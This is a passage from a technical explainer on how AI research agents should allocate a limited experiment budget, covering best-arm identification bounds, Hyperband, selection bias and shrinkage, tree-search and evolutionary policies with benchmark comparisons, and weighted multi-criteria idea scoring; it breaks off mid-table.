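To distinguish two options whose true scores differ by $\Delta$, an agent needs a number of trials proportional to $1/\Delta^2$, so halving the gap takes four times as many. Let $\Delta_i$ be the gap between the best option and the one ranked $i$-th. Two common measures of difficulty are

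$$H_1 = \sum_{i=2}^{K} \frac{1}{\Delta_i^2}, \qquad H_2 = \max_{i \ge 2} \frac{i}{\Delta_i^2}.$$

$H_1$ adds up the difficulty of ruling out each rival. $H_2$ arises from the way successive rejects works. Suppose the agent drops the best option when $s$ options remain. At least one of the remaining options must have a true rank of $s$ or worse, so the best option must have a lower average than an option at least $\Delta_s$ worse. Each has had at least $(T-K)/(Ls)$ trials by then. For scores between 0 and 1, a standard inequality (Hoeffding's) limits the chance of such a reversal to

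$$\exp\left(-\frac{T-K}{L\,s}\,\Delta_s^2\right) \le \exp\left(-\frac{T-K}{L\,H_2}\right).$$

Adding up all the ways this can happen, Audibert and colleagues find that successive rejects picks a wrong option with probability at most $\frac{K(K-1)}{2}$ times the right-hand side. *Nonlinear Sequential Accepts and Rejects for Identification of Top Arms* (2017) lists the corresponding bound for sequential halving:

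$$P(\text{wrong pick}) \le 3\log_2 K\,\exp\left(-\frac{T}{8 H_2 \log_2 K}\right).$$

In the example with one close rival, $H_2$ is 8 in units of the noise. If all seven rivals were that close, it would be 32. The equal split tests the six poor options as often as the close one, so its guarantee depends on $K/\Delta_2^2$, which is 32 in both cases.

The bounds are useful for comparing problems but not for choosing a budget. Suppose eight pass/fail options include one that passes 20 percentage points more often than the rest. Bringing the bound on the chance of choosing the wrong option below 5% takes about 2,800 trials with successive rejects and about 25,000 with sequential halving. Splitting 600 trials equally would be enough to bring the actual chance below 5%. With 48 trials, both bounds exceed 1, so they guarantee nothing.

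### Limits that apply to every rule

Some agents can keep testing until they reach a chosen level of confidence. To limit the chance of error to $\delta$, such an agent needs about $H_1\ln(1/\delta)$ trials when $\delta$ is small. Many researchers expected the same relationship to hold for a fixed budget. Carpentier and Locatelli (2016), in *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem*, prove that it doesn't. For every rule, there is at least one problem on which

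$$P(\text{wrong pick}) \ge \frac16 \exp\left(-\frac{400\,T}{H_1 \ln K}\right).$$

The extra $\ln K$ arises because the rule must divide up the budget without knowing how hard the problem is. Successive rejects has about the same extra $\ln K$ on the hardest problems, so no rule can improve on its guarantee except in the constants. The constants are large, though, and the theorem covers only hard problems with big budgets. With eight options, it applies only when the upper limit on $H_1$ is at least 704 and the budget is at least about 7,000 trials.

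However, finding the best option with a fixed budget can't be much harder than finding it at a chosen confidence. *Fixed Budget is No Harder Than Fixed Confidence in Best-Arm Identification* (Balagopalan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to turn any method that stops at a chosen confidence into one that works with a fixed budget. The agent divides its budget into rounds and starts by requiring an extremely low chance of error. If the method hasn't finished when a round's trials run out, the agent starts a new round that allows a higher chance of error. It recommends the first answer the method returns. The converted method needs as many trials as the original, up to logarithmic factors, even when the options are related.

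For many types of problem, no single rule for dividing a fixed budget is best in every case. Researchers say that a problem type has a "complexity" if there is a limit on how fast the chance of error can fall and one rule reaches that limit in every case. Such a rule exists for an agent that may stop when it is confident. *On the Existence of a Complexity in Fixed Budget Bandit Identification* (Degenne, 2023) proved that, with a fixed budget, none exists for two pass/fail options, or for options with normal noise if there are more than about 380 billion of them. *Fundamental Limitations of Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification* (Goldberger, 2026) extended this to three or more options with normal noise, pass/fail results and many other kinds.

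Goldberger compares each rule with a planner who knows the true scores and fixes the best division of trials in advance. With eight options, every rule that eventually finds the best one needs, on some problem, at least 1.67 times as many trials as the planner to reach the same very low chance of error. With three options, the factor is 1.17. This is because some problems require most of the trials for one pair of options, others require them for a different option, and no rule can reliably distinguish these problems in time.

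An agent can still choose a rule that does well over a wide range of problems. If the noise is normal and equal for all options, Khair and Komiyama's schedule guarantees at least 11/12 of the best possible rate relative to $H_1$. For the original successive rejects, the guaranteed share falls towards 1/4 as the number of options grows. Goldberger also cites a 2025 result by Guido Imbens and colleagues for the same kind of noise and at least three options. It shows that one elimination rule does better on every problem than splitting the trials equally.

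### Unknown budgets and good-enough answers

Both elimination rules require the number of trials in advance, but a research agent may have a budget in dollars and only a rough idea of what each trial will cost. Komiyama, Jang and Honda (2025), in *Rate-optimal Design for Anytime Best Arm Identification*, present a rule called Almost Tracking that doesn't require this number. In their experiments, it beat fixed-budget rules as well as other rules that don't require the number. Its proven guarantee is weak because, according to Khair and Komiyama, the constant in it is impractically large.

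The chance of a wrong pick can also be too strict a measure. In the example with one close rival, a mistake nearly always means choosing the option that scores 72.5 instead of the one that scores 74, so the average simple regret is only 0.29 points with an equal split and 0.14 with sequential halving. *Revisiting Simple Regret* (Zhao, Stephens and colleagues, 2022) proves that the worst-case simple regret of sequential halving is proportional to $\sqrt{K/T}$, apart from logarithmic factors, which is about the best any rule can achieve.

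They also show that a good option can be as easy to find in a long list as in a short one. When the true scores fall off smoothly from best to worst, a longer list contains more good options as well as more bad ones. The number of trials needed per unit of confidence then depends on how close to the best the agent wants to be, not on the length of the list. Zhao and colleagues found roughly this pattern among the 150 best entries in a *New Yorker* cartoon caption contest.

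If there are fewer trials than options, the agent can't test them all. Zhao and colleagues propose running sequential halving on random subsets of the options, starting with a small subset and moving to larger ones. An agent with nine trials and 50 ideas could test three ideas three times each.

Sometimes any option above a target will do, such as any that beats the incumbent. *Halve-Then-Greedy* (Li, Jun and colleagues, 2026) divides the budget for this case. The agent uses up to a third of the budget to test all the options equally and up to another third on halving. It uses the rest on whichever option is currently most likely to beat the target, even if it dropped that option earlier. This works well when several options beat the target, because the agent needs good evidence for only one of them. But with eight options the method needs at least 96 trials, and with fewer it tests the options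 in rotation.

### Why expected improvement neglects the runners-up

With noisy results, expected improvement (EI) can favor repeating the option that already leads. Suppose the score to beat is the best predicted mean, and ignore the prior for simplicity. After $n$ trials of the leader, its predicted mean equals the score to beat and its standard deviation is $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, so its EI is about $0.4\,\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. This falls slowly as $n$ grows, while the EI of a rival that is $\Delta$ behind after $m$ trials falls much faster, roughly as $e^{-m\Delta^2/2\sigma^2}$.

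If a rival's average is one noise standard deviation behind the leader's and neither average changes, EI doesn't give the rival a second trial until the leader has had 23. The rival gets its third trial only after the leader has had about 250, and its fourth after nearly 1,700. In 2016 Ilya Ryzhov proved that, in the long run, the number of trials EI gives each rival grows only as the logarithm of the total. Rules that keep cumulative regret low follow the same pattern.

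More trials of the leader help little once most of the uncertainty is about the rival's score. If the agent gives 46 trials to the leader and 2 to a rival whose true score is one noise standard deviation lower, the rival will have the higher average 8% of the time. With 24 trials each, this happens less than 0.1% of the time.

Top-two rules fix this by choosing a leader and a challenger at each step and testing each about half the time. In top-two Thompson sampling, which Daniel Russo proposed, the leader is the option that ordinary Thompson sampling would run. The agent then keeps drawing new sets of plausible scores until a different option scores highest, and that option becomes the challenger. The challenger is usually a close rival or an option that the agent has hardly tested.

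*Improving the Expected Improvement Algorithm* makes a similar change to EI. The leader is the option most likely to score highest by EI's own measure, and the challenger is the option with the largest expected improvement over the leader's true score:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(f(x) - f(x_{\text{leader}}),\,0)\bigr].$$

This counts the uncertainty in both scores, and the leader can't be its own challenger.

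The share of trials that goes to the leader is adjustable and usually set to one half. A top-two rule reaches the best possible long-run rate only if this share is exactly right for the true scores, as *Asymptotically Optimal Linear Best Feasible Arm Identification with Fixed Budget* (2025) points out for the Thompson version. One half is a sensible default when the agent doesn't know the scores. The strongest guarantees apply to agents that test until they are confident, so top-two rules are not necessarily the best choice for every fixed budget.

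### Short runs for many, long runs for few

A training run produces results before it finishes, so an agent can drop a poor run early. *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2015) applies sequential halving to this case. The agent trains every candidate for a short time, drops the worse half and continues training the rest instead of repeating their trials.

The difficulty is choosing the length of the first round. Short runs let the agent try many candidates, but their results may be a poor guide to the final scores. Hyperband, which Lisha Li and colleagues published in 2018, tries several lengths. If a full run takes eight hours and the agent drops about half the candidates each time, it runs four groups:

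| Group | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 runs of 1 hour | 4 of 2 hours | 2 of 4 hours | 1 of 8 hours |
| 2 | 6 runs of 2 hours | 3 of 4 hours | 1 of 8 hours | – |
| 3 | 4 runs of 4 hours | 2 of 8 hours | – | – |
| 4 | 4 runs of 8 hours | – | – | – |

Each group takes 32 hours if the agent restarts the runs in every round. All four groups take 128 hours and cover 22 candidates. Training all 22 in full would take 176 hours. If the agent can pause and resume runs, the four groups take 98 hours.

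Early results can mislead when some candidates improve slowly at first. A low learning rate, which makes a model change less at each training step, often has this effect. Suppose one candidate scores 60 after an hour and 68 after eight, while another scores 50 and then 75. Group 1 would probably drop the second candidate after an hour, but group 4 would train it to the end. If early results are reliable, though, group 1 alone would have been enough, and the agent will have used four times as much of its budget as it needed.

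The agent can also use the fourth group to check how far to trust short runs, because every candidate in it has both an early and a final score. In the other groups, only candidates that did well early have final scores. Four runs are few for this check, but they can reveal a complete reversal like the one above. In the tests by Foster and colleagues, five-minute pilot experiments were nearly as informative as four-hour ones, so short first rounds may often work for changes to machine-learning programs.

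A budget of nine full runs gives an agent 72 hours, enough for two of the four groups. Groups 1 and 3 would cover 12 candidates and reduce the risk of dropping one that starts slowly.

### The winner looks better than it is

Suppose an agent tries 20 options once each, and all 20 are equally good. The highest result will on average be 1.87 noise standard deviations above the true score, because the agent has picked the luckiest trial. This selection bias grows slowly with the number of options, from 0.56 standard deviations for 2 options to 1.54 for 10 and 2.51 for 100. If the noise has a standard deviation of 3 points, an agent that reports the best of 20 results can claim a gain of 5.6 points when there is none.

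Dropping options in stages also biases their averages. *On conditional versus marginal bias in multi-armed bandits* (2020) proves that sequential halving makes each option's average too low, taken over many repetitions of the whole procedure. An option with unlucky early results gets no more trials, so its average stays low, while a lucky one gets more trials that bring its average back down. An agent looking for a dropped idea to revive should therefore expect these ideas to be somewhat better than their averages. The winner's average can still be too high.

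The simplest remedy is to repeat trials. Running $n$ trials of each option shrinks the bias by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$. But reducing the bias among 20 equally good options to half a noise standard deviation takes 14 trials each, or 280 in all. Even a strict test leaves some bias if the agent applies it to many options. In the Prime Intellect study, a recipe needed eight training runs to qualify as a record, and the best of 20 equally good recipes would still look 0.66 noise standard deviations better than it is. Language models seldom repeat a run, according to the TasteVal tests described in a later section.

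Retesting only the winner and ignoring the results that led to its selection takes far fewer trials. After 20 single trials, four fresh trials of the winner bring the total to 24 and give an unbiased estimate with a standard error of half a noise standard deviation. If the agent wants to know how much the winner improves on the incumbent, and the incumbent's score is also noisy, it needs fresh trials of both. Fresh trials correct the estimate, but they help the agent choose among the 20 options only if it retests several of the leading ones.

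The fresh trials should also use new test data where possible. Reusing the same tasks keeps any advantage that came from the choice of tasks, as it would have for the retrained copy of Qwen3.8-27B.

Shrinkage needs no extra trials. The agent moves each average towards the score it expected before testing:

$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{n\,\bar{y} + \lambda\, m}{n + \lambda}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\sigma^2}{s_0^2},$$

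where $\bar{y}$ is the average of $n$ trials, $m$ is the prior mean, $\sigma$ is the noise and $s_0$ is the standard deviation of the true scores. Li and colleagues use this formula to update their predictions. It has the same effect as adding $\lambda$ imaginary trials that all returned $m$.

Suppose $m$ is 60 and both standard deviations are 3, so $\lambda = 1$. An option that scored 66 in its only trial gets a corrected score of 63. One that averaged 65 over four trials gets 64, so the second option moves ahead. If every option has had the same number of trials, shrinkage leaves their order unchanged and only corrects the size of the claimed gain.

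With an accurate prior, the winner's corrected score is right on average, even though the agent picked it for its high result. In this example, the best of 20 single results would average 67.9, and its true score would average 64, as the formula predicts. But the agent has to know $\sigma$ and $s_0$. It can estimate $\sigma$ by repeating a few trials, then subtract the noise variance from the variance of the 20 results to estimate the variance of the true scores. If it overestimates $s_0$, it shrinks the score too little and some of the bias remains.

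An agent can combine these remedies with sequential halving by setting aside part of its budget. In the example with eight options and one close rival, suppose it runs 1, 3 and 6 trials per option in the three stages. That uses 32 trials and gives each finalist 10 instead of 14, which lowers the chance of picking the best option from 91% to 87%. The agent then uses the other 16 trials for eight fresh tests of the winner and eight of the incumbent, which give an unbiased estimate of the gain with a standard error of 1.5 points.

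## Search trees and the choice of which line of work to continue

Most of the methods described so far start from a list of candidates. An agent that improves a program writes its candidates as it goes, mostly by modifying versions it has already tested. Before each trial, it has to decide whether to continue its best line of work, branch off by making a different change to an earlier version, or start a new design.

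These choices form a tree in which each node is a candidate and its children are modified versions of it. A node's score measures how good that candidate is, but the agent needs to know how good its descendants could become. Suppose the best line of work has reached 72 and each further change adds 0.5 points. A new design would score only 65 in its first trial but gain 4 points with each change after that. With three trials left, the old line would finish ahead, 73.5 to 73, but with four left, the new one would win, 77 to 74. An agent that judges the new design by its first score would drop it in both cases.

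*AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan et al., 2025) divides an AI research agent into two main parts. The search policy picks which version of a solution to work on, and the operators are the steps in which a language model drafts, improves, repairs or combines solutions.

### Keep or revert

Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, released in 2026, has the simplest search policy:

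1. The agent changes the incumbent's training code.
2. It trains a model for a fixed time and measures the validation score, which comes from data held back from training.
3. If the score is strictly better, the new version becomes the incumbent. If not, the agent discards the change. If the code crashes, the agent makes a limited number of attempts to fix it.

This is called hill climbing. The agent keeps only one version, so it can't return to a promising idea that failed at first.

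Noise also leads an agent to accept worthless changes, which makes it less likely to accept real improvements later. Suppose an agent accepts any change that beats its best score so far, and tries 100 changes that have no effect. The first has a 1 in 2 chance of beating the starting score by luck, the second has a 1 in 3 chance of beating both earlier scores, and so on. On average, the agent accepts about four of these changes, and the selection bias described earlier leaves its recorded score 2.5 noise standard deviations too high. A later change that improves the true score by one noise standard deviation then has less than a 1 in 10 chance of being accepted.

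When a gain is small enough to be noise, the agents in *AUTOSCIENTISTS* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) repeat the experiment with a second random seed before they accept the gain.

### Greedy tree search

AIDE, an agent from 2025, keeps every solution it has tested. It first drafts several separate solutions. After that, it normally makes one measurable change to the solution with the best validation score, but with some probability it instead tries to repair one that crashed.

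AIDE always improves the version with the best score, as a hill climber does, so its tree makes less difference than one might expect. It develops a second draft only if that draft scores highest. It explores more than a hill climber only through its initial drafts and its repairs.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search sometimes continues a branch that isn't in the lead. The version in Toledo and colleagues' software, AIRA-dojo, repeats three steps:

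1. Select. Starting from the root, the agent moves to the child with the highest UCT score, then to that node's best child, until it reaches a node without children.
2. Expand. It writes and runs several modified versions of that node, five by default, and tries to repair any that crash.
3. Back up. It adds each result to the running average of every node on the path back to the root.

UCT stands for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees". For a node $v$ with parent $u$,

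$$\mathrm{UCT}(v) = Q(v) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(u)}{N(v)}},$$

where $Q(v)$ is the average result in that branch, $N$ counts the results that have passed through a node, and $c$ sets how much the agent explores. The formula applies the upper-confidence-bound principle, with the number of results as the measure of uncertainty.

Suppose a node has 12 results: its own, nine in branch A with an average of 0.80, and two in branch B with an average of 0.70. With $c = 0.25$, A scores 0.93 and B scores 0.98, so the agent continues B. With $c = 0$, it would have continued A. If B's next result is also 0.70, A moves narrowly ahead at $c = 0.25$.

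### Progressive widening

UCT can fail when the agent invents its own candidates. An untested child has no results, so UCT gives it a very large bonus, and the agent tries every untested child before returning to a tested one. The legal moves in a board game run out, but a language model can nearly always propose another idea, so the agent could keep adding new branches at the root and never develop any of them.

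Progressive widening, a technique from game-playing programs, prevents this by tying the number of branches to the number of visits. A node with $N$ visits may have at most

$$C N^{a}$$

children, rounded down, where $C$ is positive and $a$ lies between 0 and 1. With $C = 1$ and $a = 0.5$, a node can have a second child after 4 visits, a third after 9 and a tenth after 100. At the limit, the agent has to continue one of the existing branches, which it can choose by UCT. An $a$ close to 1 lets it add ideas almost every time, while an $a$ close to 0 confines it to its first few.

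Those settings are rather strict for an agent with nine trials, because the root can get a third branch only as the budget runs out. Setting $C = 2$ allows two branches immediately and four after the fourth visit.

AIRA-dojo uses a cruder limit. It adds a fixed number of children when it expands a node and none afterwards, so the agent can't add a sixth child if the first five turn out badly.

### Evolutionary populations

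An evolutionary agent keeps a fixed number of versions, called a population, and improves them together. In AIRA-dojo, the agent picks parents, the versions it will build on, with probability proportional to their scores, after rescaling so that the worst result seen so far counts as 0 and the best as 1. If a population had three versions with rescaled scores of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, the agent would pick them 57%, 29% and 14% of the time. It then either improves one parent or combines parts of two, and the new versions replace the worst in the population.

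Combining solutions from separate lines of work lets a new experiment build on all of them, which a tree with one parent per node doesn't allow. But a population can fill up with near copies of its best member. OpenEvolve, another evolutionary agent, counters this by sorting programs into a grid by length and by how much they differ from others. It keeps the best program in each cell, so an unusual program can survive even if its score is mediocre.

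### How much the search policy matters

*AIRA_2* (2026) finds that many new research agents differ from earlier ones in several parts at once, which makes it hard to tell which part helped. Toledo and colleagues changed the parts separately. They gave their agents 24 hours and one GPU for each of 22 past competitions from the data-science site Kaggle, and measured the share of runs that would have won a medal.

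Replacing greedy selection with UCT or an evolutionary population made little difference with AIDE's original operators. The researchers then wrote better operators, which prompt the model for simple ideas first and more complex ones later. When the model proposes an idea, it receives only earlier modifications of the same version, which encourages variety. When it repairs code, it receives all previous attempts at that repair.

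| Change | Medal rate |
|---|---|
| Better software environment (AIDE with o1-preview) | from 35.2% to 45.9% |
| Better operators (greedy search with DeepSeek R1) | from 39.8% to 45.5% |
| UCT instead of greedy search (better operators, DeepSeek R1) | from 45.5% to about 47% |
| Submitting the version with the best test score, not the best validation score | up by 9 to 13 points |

The search policy mattered least. UCT and greedy search won medals about equally often when the agent used a stronger model, o3. The last row is an upper limit because a real agent can't see test scores, but it shows how much an agent can lose by submitting the wrong version from its tree.

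The same comparison suggests a different advantage of exploration. When test scores were used only to choose the final version, UCT and the evolutionary agent matched agents that had used test scores throughout, but the greedy agents closed only a little over 60% of the gap. Misleading validation scores had apparently led the greedy agents away from good solutions, while UCT and the evolutionary agent had found good solutions but failed to submit them.

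Extending the runs to 90 hours did not settle which policy was better. The UCT agent got worse after about 50 hours as it overfit its solutions to the validation data. The greedy agent with the better operators reached about 53% before it also got worse.

### Starting greedy and branching after a stall

*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared six search policies using the same code editor and language model, GPT-5.4. Each agent had 100 trials on each of 18 machine-learning research tasks, with three runs per task. The score is the improvement over the starting method, usually measured as a share of the metric's full range.

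The researchers suspected that hill climbing does well when small changes often help and stalls when they rarely do. They split the tasks in half by how much improvement the agents had found for a given amount of change to the code. They also built a seventh agent, AdaptiveSearch, which works as follows:

1. It starts as a hill climber.
2. After at least 51 trials, it checks whether the best score has risen by more than 0.025 over the last 50. If not, it switches permanently to branching.
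3. It starts up to three branches from the best versions so far, fewer if the budget is nearly spent. The first idea in each branch must use a different mechanism, not just different settings.
4. It gives the branches one trial each in turn, and within each branch it keeps or reverts changes as before.

| Agent | All 18 tasks | Nine tasks with frequent gains | Nine tasks with rare gains |
|---|---|---|---|
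| AdaptiveSearch | 0.208 | 0.345 | 0.071 |
| AI Scientist-v2 (tree search in four stages) | 0.193 | 0.318 | 0.067 |
| autoresearch | 0.192 | 0.349 | 0.035 |
| AIDE | 0.178 | 0.300 | 0.056 |
| OpenEvolve | 0.151 | 0.239 | 0.062 |
| AI Scientist-v1 (separate ideas, each developed alone) | 0.132 | 0.231 | 0.033 |
| AIRA (UCT) | 0.132 | 0.219 | 0.044 |

The simplest agent almost matched the most elaborate of the original six. UCT, which had a slight lead with one model in AIRA-dojo, tied for last here. One reason may be that it generates several children each time it expands a node. With five children per expansion, 100 trials allow only about 20 choices of which node to expand.

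The evidence that hill climbing fails when gains are rare is weaker than it looks in the table. Two of the nine tasks with rare gains account for nearly all of the difference between autoresearch and AI Scientist-v2. The researchers also classified the tasks using the agents' own results, so a task could count as having rare gains partly because the agents did badly on it.

AdaptiveSearch's overall lead of 0.015 is small too. AI Scientist-v2's results on one continual-learning task varied enough between runs to give its overall average a standard error of about 0.01 on their own. AdaptiveSearch also had an advantage that an agent facing a new task wouldn't have. It used the greatest distance from the starting code reached in the earlier runs on the same task to judge whether a stalled branch had moved far enough.

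*AUTOSCIENTISTS* offers some independent support for branching after a stall. Its teams of agents pursue several directions at once, and when progress stops they discuss the results and regroup. On a language-model training task, they needed 34 experiments to match a result that took autoresearch 65. Starting from a version the teams had already improved, they found seven more improvements, while autoresearch found none in 100 experiments. But the teams also criticised each other's proposals and shared a record of failures, so branching may not explain the whole difference.

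A stall is hard to recognise with few trials. Suppose each change has a 10% chance of helping in a productive line of work and a 2% chance in an exhausted one. Fifty failures in a row are about 70 times as likely in the exhausted line, but four are only 1.4 times as likely, so an agent with nine trials would learn almost nothing from four failures. It has to rely more on its reasons for expecting the next change to work.

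Shorter budgets also favour agents that start quickly. In runs that found any improvement, autoresearch first beat the starting method after about 9 trials on average, and AI Scientist-v2 after about 16. AI Scientist-v2 made 30% of its progress in the second half of the budget, and would have missed that progress if stopped halfway.

Variety alone did not predict success. In a February 2026 version of the benchmark, with eight tasks, Zou and colleagues had reported that agents did better when their programs were more spread out. In the larger May study, the correlation with the final score was only 0.09 for the same measure of spread, which could be chance, and 0.01 for the number of distinct types of solution.

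### PrimeScientist: narrowing the search as the budget runs out

AdaptiveSearch shifts from exploitation to exploration when it stalls. PrimeScientist, which Yu and colleagues released in September 2026, shifts from exploration to exploitation as its budget shrinks, because exploration loses value near the end.

The system's tree consists of research plans, some of them untested. One language-model agent, the reflector, writes the plans, and a second agent carries them out. At each step, the system starts at the root and repeatedly picks a child at random until it reaches a plan with no children to choose from. If that plan hasn't been run, the second agent runs it. If it has, the reflector reads the result and writes up to three new plans as children of that plan.

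The chance of picking a child $v$ of node $u$ is proportional to the weight

$$w(v) = \begin{cases} Q(v)^{\alpha} & \text{if } v \text{ has a result,} \\ \bigl(Q(u)\sqrt{P(v)}\bigr)^{\alpha} & \text{if it has none,} \end{cases} \qquad \alpha = \min\left(\frac{1}{r},\, 10\right).$$

$Q$ is the average result in a branch, $P(v)$ is the reflector's 0-to-1 estimate of how promising an untested plan is, and $r$ is the share of the budget remaining. For two branches with average results of 0.8 and 0.4, the odds of picking the better one change as follows.

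| Budget left | $\alpha$ | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 2 to 1 |
| Half | 2 | 4 to 1 |
| A quarter | 4 | 16 to 1 |
| A tenth or less | 10 | 1,024 to 1 |

An untested plan with $P = 0.25$ gets half its parent's value, so its chance of being chosen over a tested sibling that matches the parent shrinks in the same way.

Unlike UCT, the rule explores by choosing at random and gives no bonus to a branch with few results. Its choices also depend on where the scale starts, because it compares ratios. Even in the last tenth of the budget, the odds of choosing a branch at 0.98 over one at 0.94 are only 1.5 to 1.

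A separate rule drops any new plan that scores more than 0.05 below its parent's current branch value and leaves its result out of the averages. This saves trials, but it would also drop the fresh design from the start of this section if that design were a child of the old line, because it began seven points behind on a 100-point scale.

On 12 tasks that ask an agent to rediscover published findings about AI, PrimeScientist scored 0.774 on average with 13.3 trials per task, and autoresearch scored 0.702 with 27. Both had a budget of 1.5 million tokens. Most of the difference comes from one task, on which PrimeScientist scored 1.000 and autoresearch scored 0.429. Without that task, the averages are 0.753 and 0.727. On six program-optimisation tasks with three searches each, both systems scored 0.436, PrimeScientist with 21.6 trials and autoresearch with 28.4.

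The best-supported benefit of PrimeScientist is that it gets similar results with fewer trials. It uses the saved tokens for planning, which took 38% of the total in one breakdown. This tradeoff is worthwhile if each trial also takes hours of GPU time, but not if trials need little compute.

### What one search per task can show

To isolate the selection rule, Yu and colleagues kept everything else in PrimeScientist fixed and ran each of four rules once on eight tasks.

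| Selection rule | Average score |
|---|---|
| PrimeScientist's rule | 0.598 |
| Greedy | 0.563 |
| UCT | 0.551 |
| Random | 0.546 |

Random choice had the best score on two tasks and tied for best on a third. PrimeScientist's rule beat UCT on seven tasks and tied on the eighth, which is unlikely to be luck. But this version of UCT used $c = \sqrt{2}$, over five times the default in AIRA-dojo. With scores between 0 and 1, an exploration bonus this large can outweigh most differences between branches, and UCT's average was close to random choice's. A lower $c$ might have done better.

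A smaller test repeated the searches on six of the tasks with a weaker model, GPT-5-mini. PrimeScientist's changing exponent averaged 0.537 over three searches per task. Fixed exponents, with two searches per task each, averaged 0.507 for an exponent of 10, 0.502 for 0 (uniform random choice), and 0.452 for 3. The lead of 0.030 over the exponent of 10 has a standard error of about 0.04, estimated from the variation between searches.

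The poor result for the exponent of 3 is odd, because one would expect a value between 0 and 10 to score somewhere near those two. Chance could explain this. It could also explain the results on QuestBench, a task about asking for missing information, where random choice came last of the four rules with GPT-5 and first with GPT-5-mini.

If GPT-5's results vary between searches as much as GPT-5-mini's did, reliably detecting a true difference of 0.035 would take about eight searches per task for each rule. The tests so far are consistent with either a modest benefit or no benefit from narrowing the search over time. As in the AgentX replay, random choice may do well because it picks from a list that has already been filtered. The reflector chooses which plans to write, and the pruning rule removes the worst results.

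### When a branch's average misleads

PrimeScientist and UCT both score a branch by its average result, but only the agent's best result counts in the end. An average makes sense in a board game because the simulated games that follow a move are repeated estimates of how good that move is. The results in a research branch come from different candidates, and the agent can ignore all but the best one.

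Suppose the best candidate so far scores 0.80. New candidates in branch A score 0.70 on average with a standard deviation of 0.05, and those in branch B score 0.60 on average with a standard deviation of 0.20. If the results follow normal distributions, a trial has a 2% chance of beating 0.80 in A and a 16% chance in B, and B's expected improvement is about 40 times as large. Yet PrimeScientist's rule favors A by 1.2 to 1 at the start of the budget and by 4.7 to 1 in the last tenth, when few trials remain.

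The average also lags behind a branch's progress. A branch whose results have risen from 0.3 to 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 has the same average as one that has scored 0.6 four times. PrimeScientist's pruning rule stops failed follow-ups from lowering a good branch's average, but it doesn't remove the weak early results of a branch that later improved.

Valuing each branch by its best result would fix both examples, but selection bias would then favour the branch with the most trials. The agent can reduce this bias by running fresh trials of the best version in each leading branch. With enough results, it can also estimate each branch's expected improvement from the trend and spread of its results. An agent that splits nine trials evenly across three branches has only three results per branch, too few to estimate the spread well, so it may do better to retest its two best versions and continue from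 the one that scores higher.

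## Combining several criteria into one score

An agent whose only goal is to raise a validation score needs one prediction per candidate. Many research agents instead judge each idea on several criteria, such as how useful it would be, how sound it is and how informative a test would be, and must then combine those judgements to make one choice.

Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepScientist*, describe a system that spent about a month on 16 GPUs trying to beat published methods on three tasks. It had to detect AI-written text, identify which agent in a team had caused a failure, and make language models run faster. For each new idea, a language model that has read the record of earlier findings gives three ratings from 0 to 100: utility $v_u$, quality $v_q$ and exploration value $v_e$. The system then tests the idea with the highest weighted sum,

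$$w_u v_u + w_q v_q + \kappa v_e.$$

The researchers set all three weights to 1. The table counts an idea as a success if it beat the existing method.

| Task | Ideas | Tested | Successes | Successes per trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text detection | 2,472 | 600 | 7 | 1.2% |
| Failure attribution | 1,077 | 196 | 12 | 6.1% |
| Faster inference | 1,330 | 312 | 2 | 0.6% |
| Total | 4,879 | 1,108 | 21 | 1.9% |

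The gains ranged from 1.9% more speed in the inference task to nearly three times the accuracy on one failure-attribution data set.

Weng and colleagues also tested 100 randomly chosen ideas per task, and their success rate was effectively zero. This is weak evidence that selection helped in two of the tasks. If random ideas had been as good as the selected ones, 100 trials would still have produced no success 31% of the time in text detection and 53% of the time in faster inference. The chance is only 0.2% in failure attribution, so nearly all the evidence that selection helped comes from that task.

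The comparison can't show whether the exploration rating helped, because random choice drops all three ratings at once. An agent that ranked ideas by utility and quality alone might have done equally well. A run with $\kappa = 0$ and everything else unchanged would test this, but the researchers do not report one.

Selection may also have worked partly by picking ideas the system could build. Experts examined 300 failed trials and found that about 60% had stopped because of implementation errors. If that share holds for all the failures, only about 450 of the 1,108 trials tested their ideas.

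### A confidence bound without measured confidence

Weng and colleagues call their rule an upper confidence bound (UCB), but it uses a rating in place of the standard deviation. UCB's regret guarantee depends on true scores staying within $\kappa$ standard deviations of the predicted scores, and on the standard deviations shrinking as results come in.

An exploration rating is a language model's judgement, and it may not meet either condition. A rating of 95 doesn't mean that the idea could turn out 95 points better than predicted. The model may give a high rating because an idea sounds unusual, and keep doing so after the system has tested several similar ideas. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply, and there is no statistical reason to set $\kappa$ to 1 or any other value.

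A rougher measure of uncertainty can still be useful if it tracks the size of the errors. Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MLE-World*, trained a small language model on about 500,000 recorded runs to predict what a machine-learning program will print, including its score, without running it. The model also assigns a probability to each way the run could end, such as a clean finish or a particular type of error. Their selection rule maximises

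$$\frac{\text{predicted score} - \text{reference score}}{|\text{reference score}|} + \beta\,(1 - p),$$

where $p$ is the probability of the most likely ending and $\beta$ sets how much the agent explores. (For errors and other metrics where lower is better, the first term changes sign.) On 1,700 programs that the model had not seen, its score predictions were more accurate when $p$ was higher. So $1-p$ does carry information about error, though Ko and colleagues are careful to call it a proxy and not a formal confidence bound.

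They also ran a test that is missing for DeepScientist, changing only $\beta$ while the agent was improving working programs. Raising $\beta$ from 0 to 1 increased the agent's average percentile on competition leaderboards from 38.6 to 45.4. Their main runs, with a tuned $\beta$ of 0.5, are less encouraging. The agent scored 52.1 with the bonus and 50.2 with greedy choice. When it was allowed to skip real runs whose results the model predicted with high confidence, greedy choice scored higher, 52.9 to 51.1. Both gaps are small enough to be due to chance.

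### Compromises that a weighted sum never picks

Suppose an agent has three ideas and scores each one for exploitation by averaging its utility and quality.

| Idea | Utility | Quality | Exploration value | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 85 | 85 | 10 | $85 + 10\kappa$ |
| Y | 40 | 40 | 95 | $40 + 95\kappa$ |
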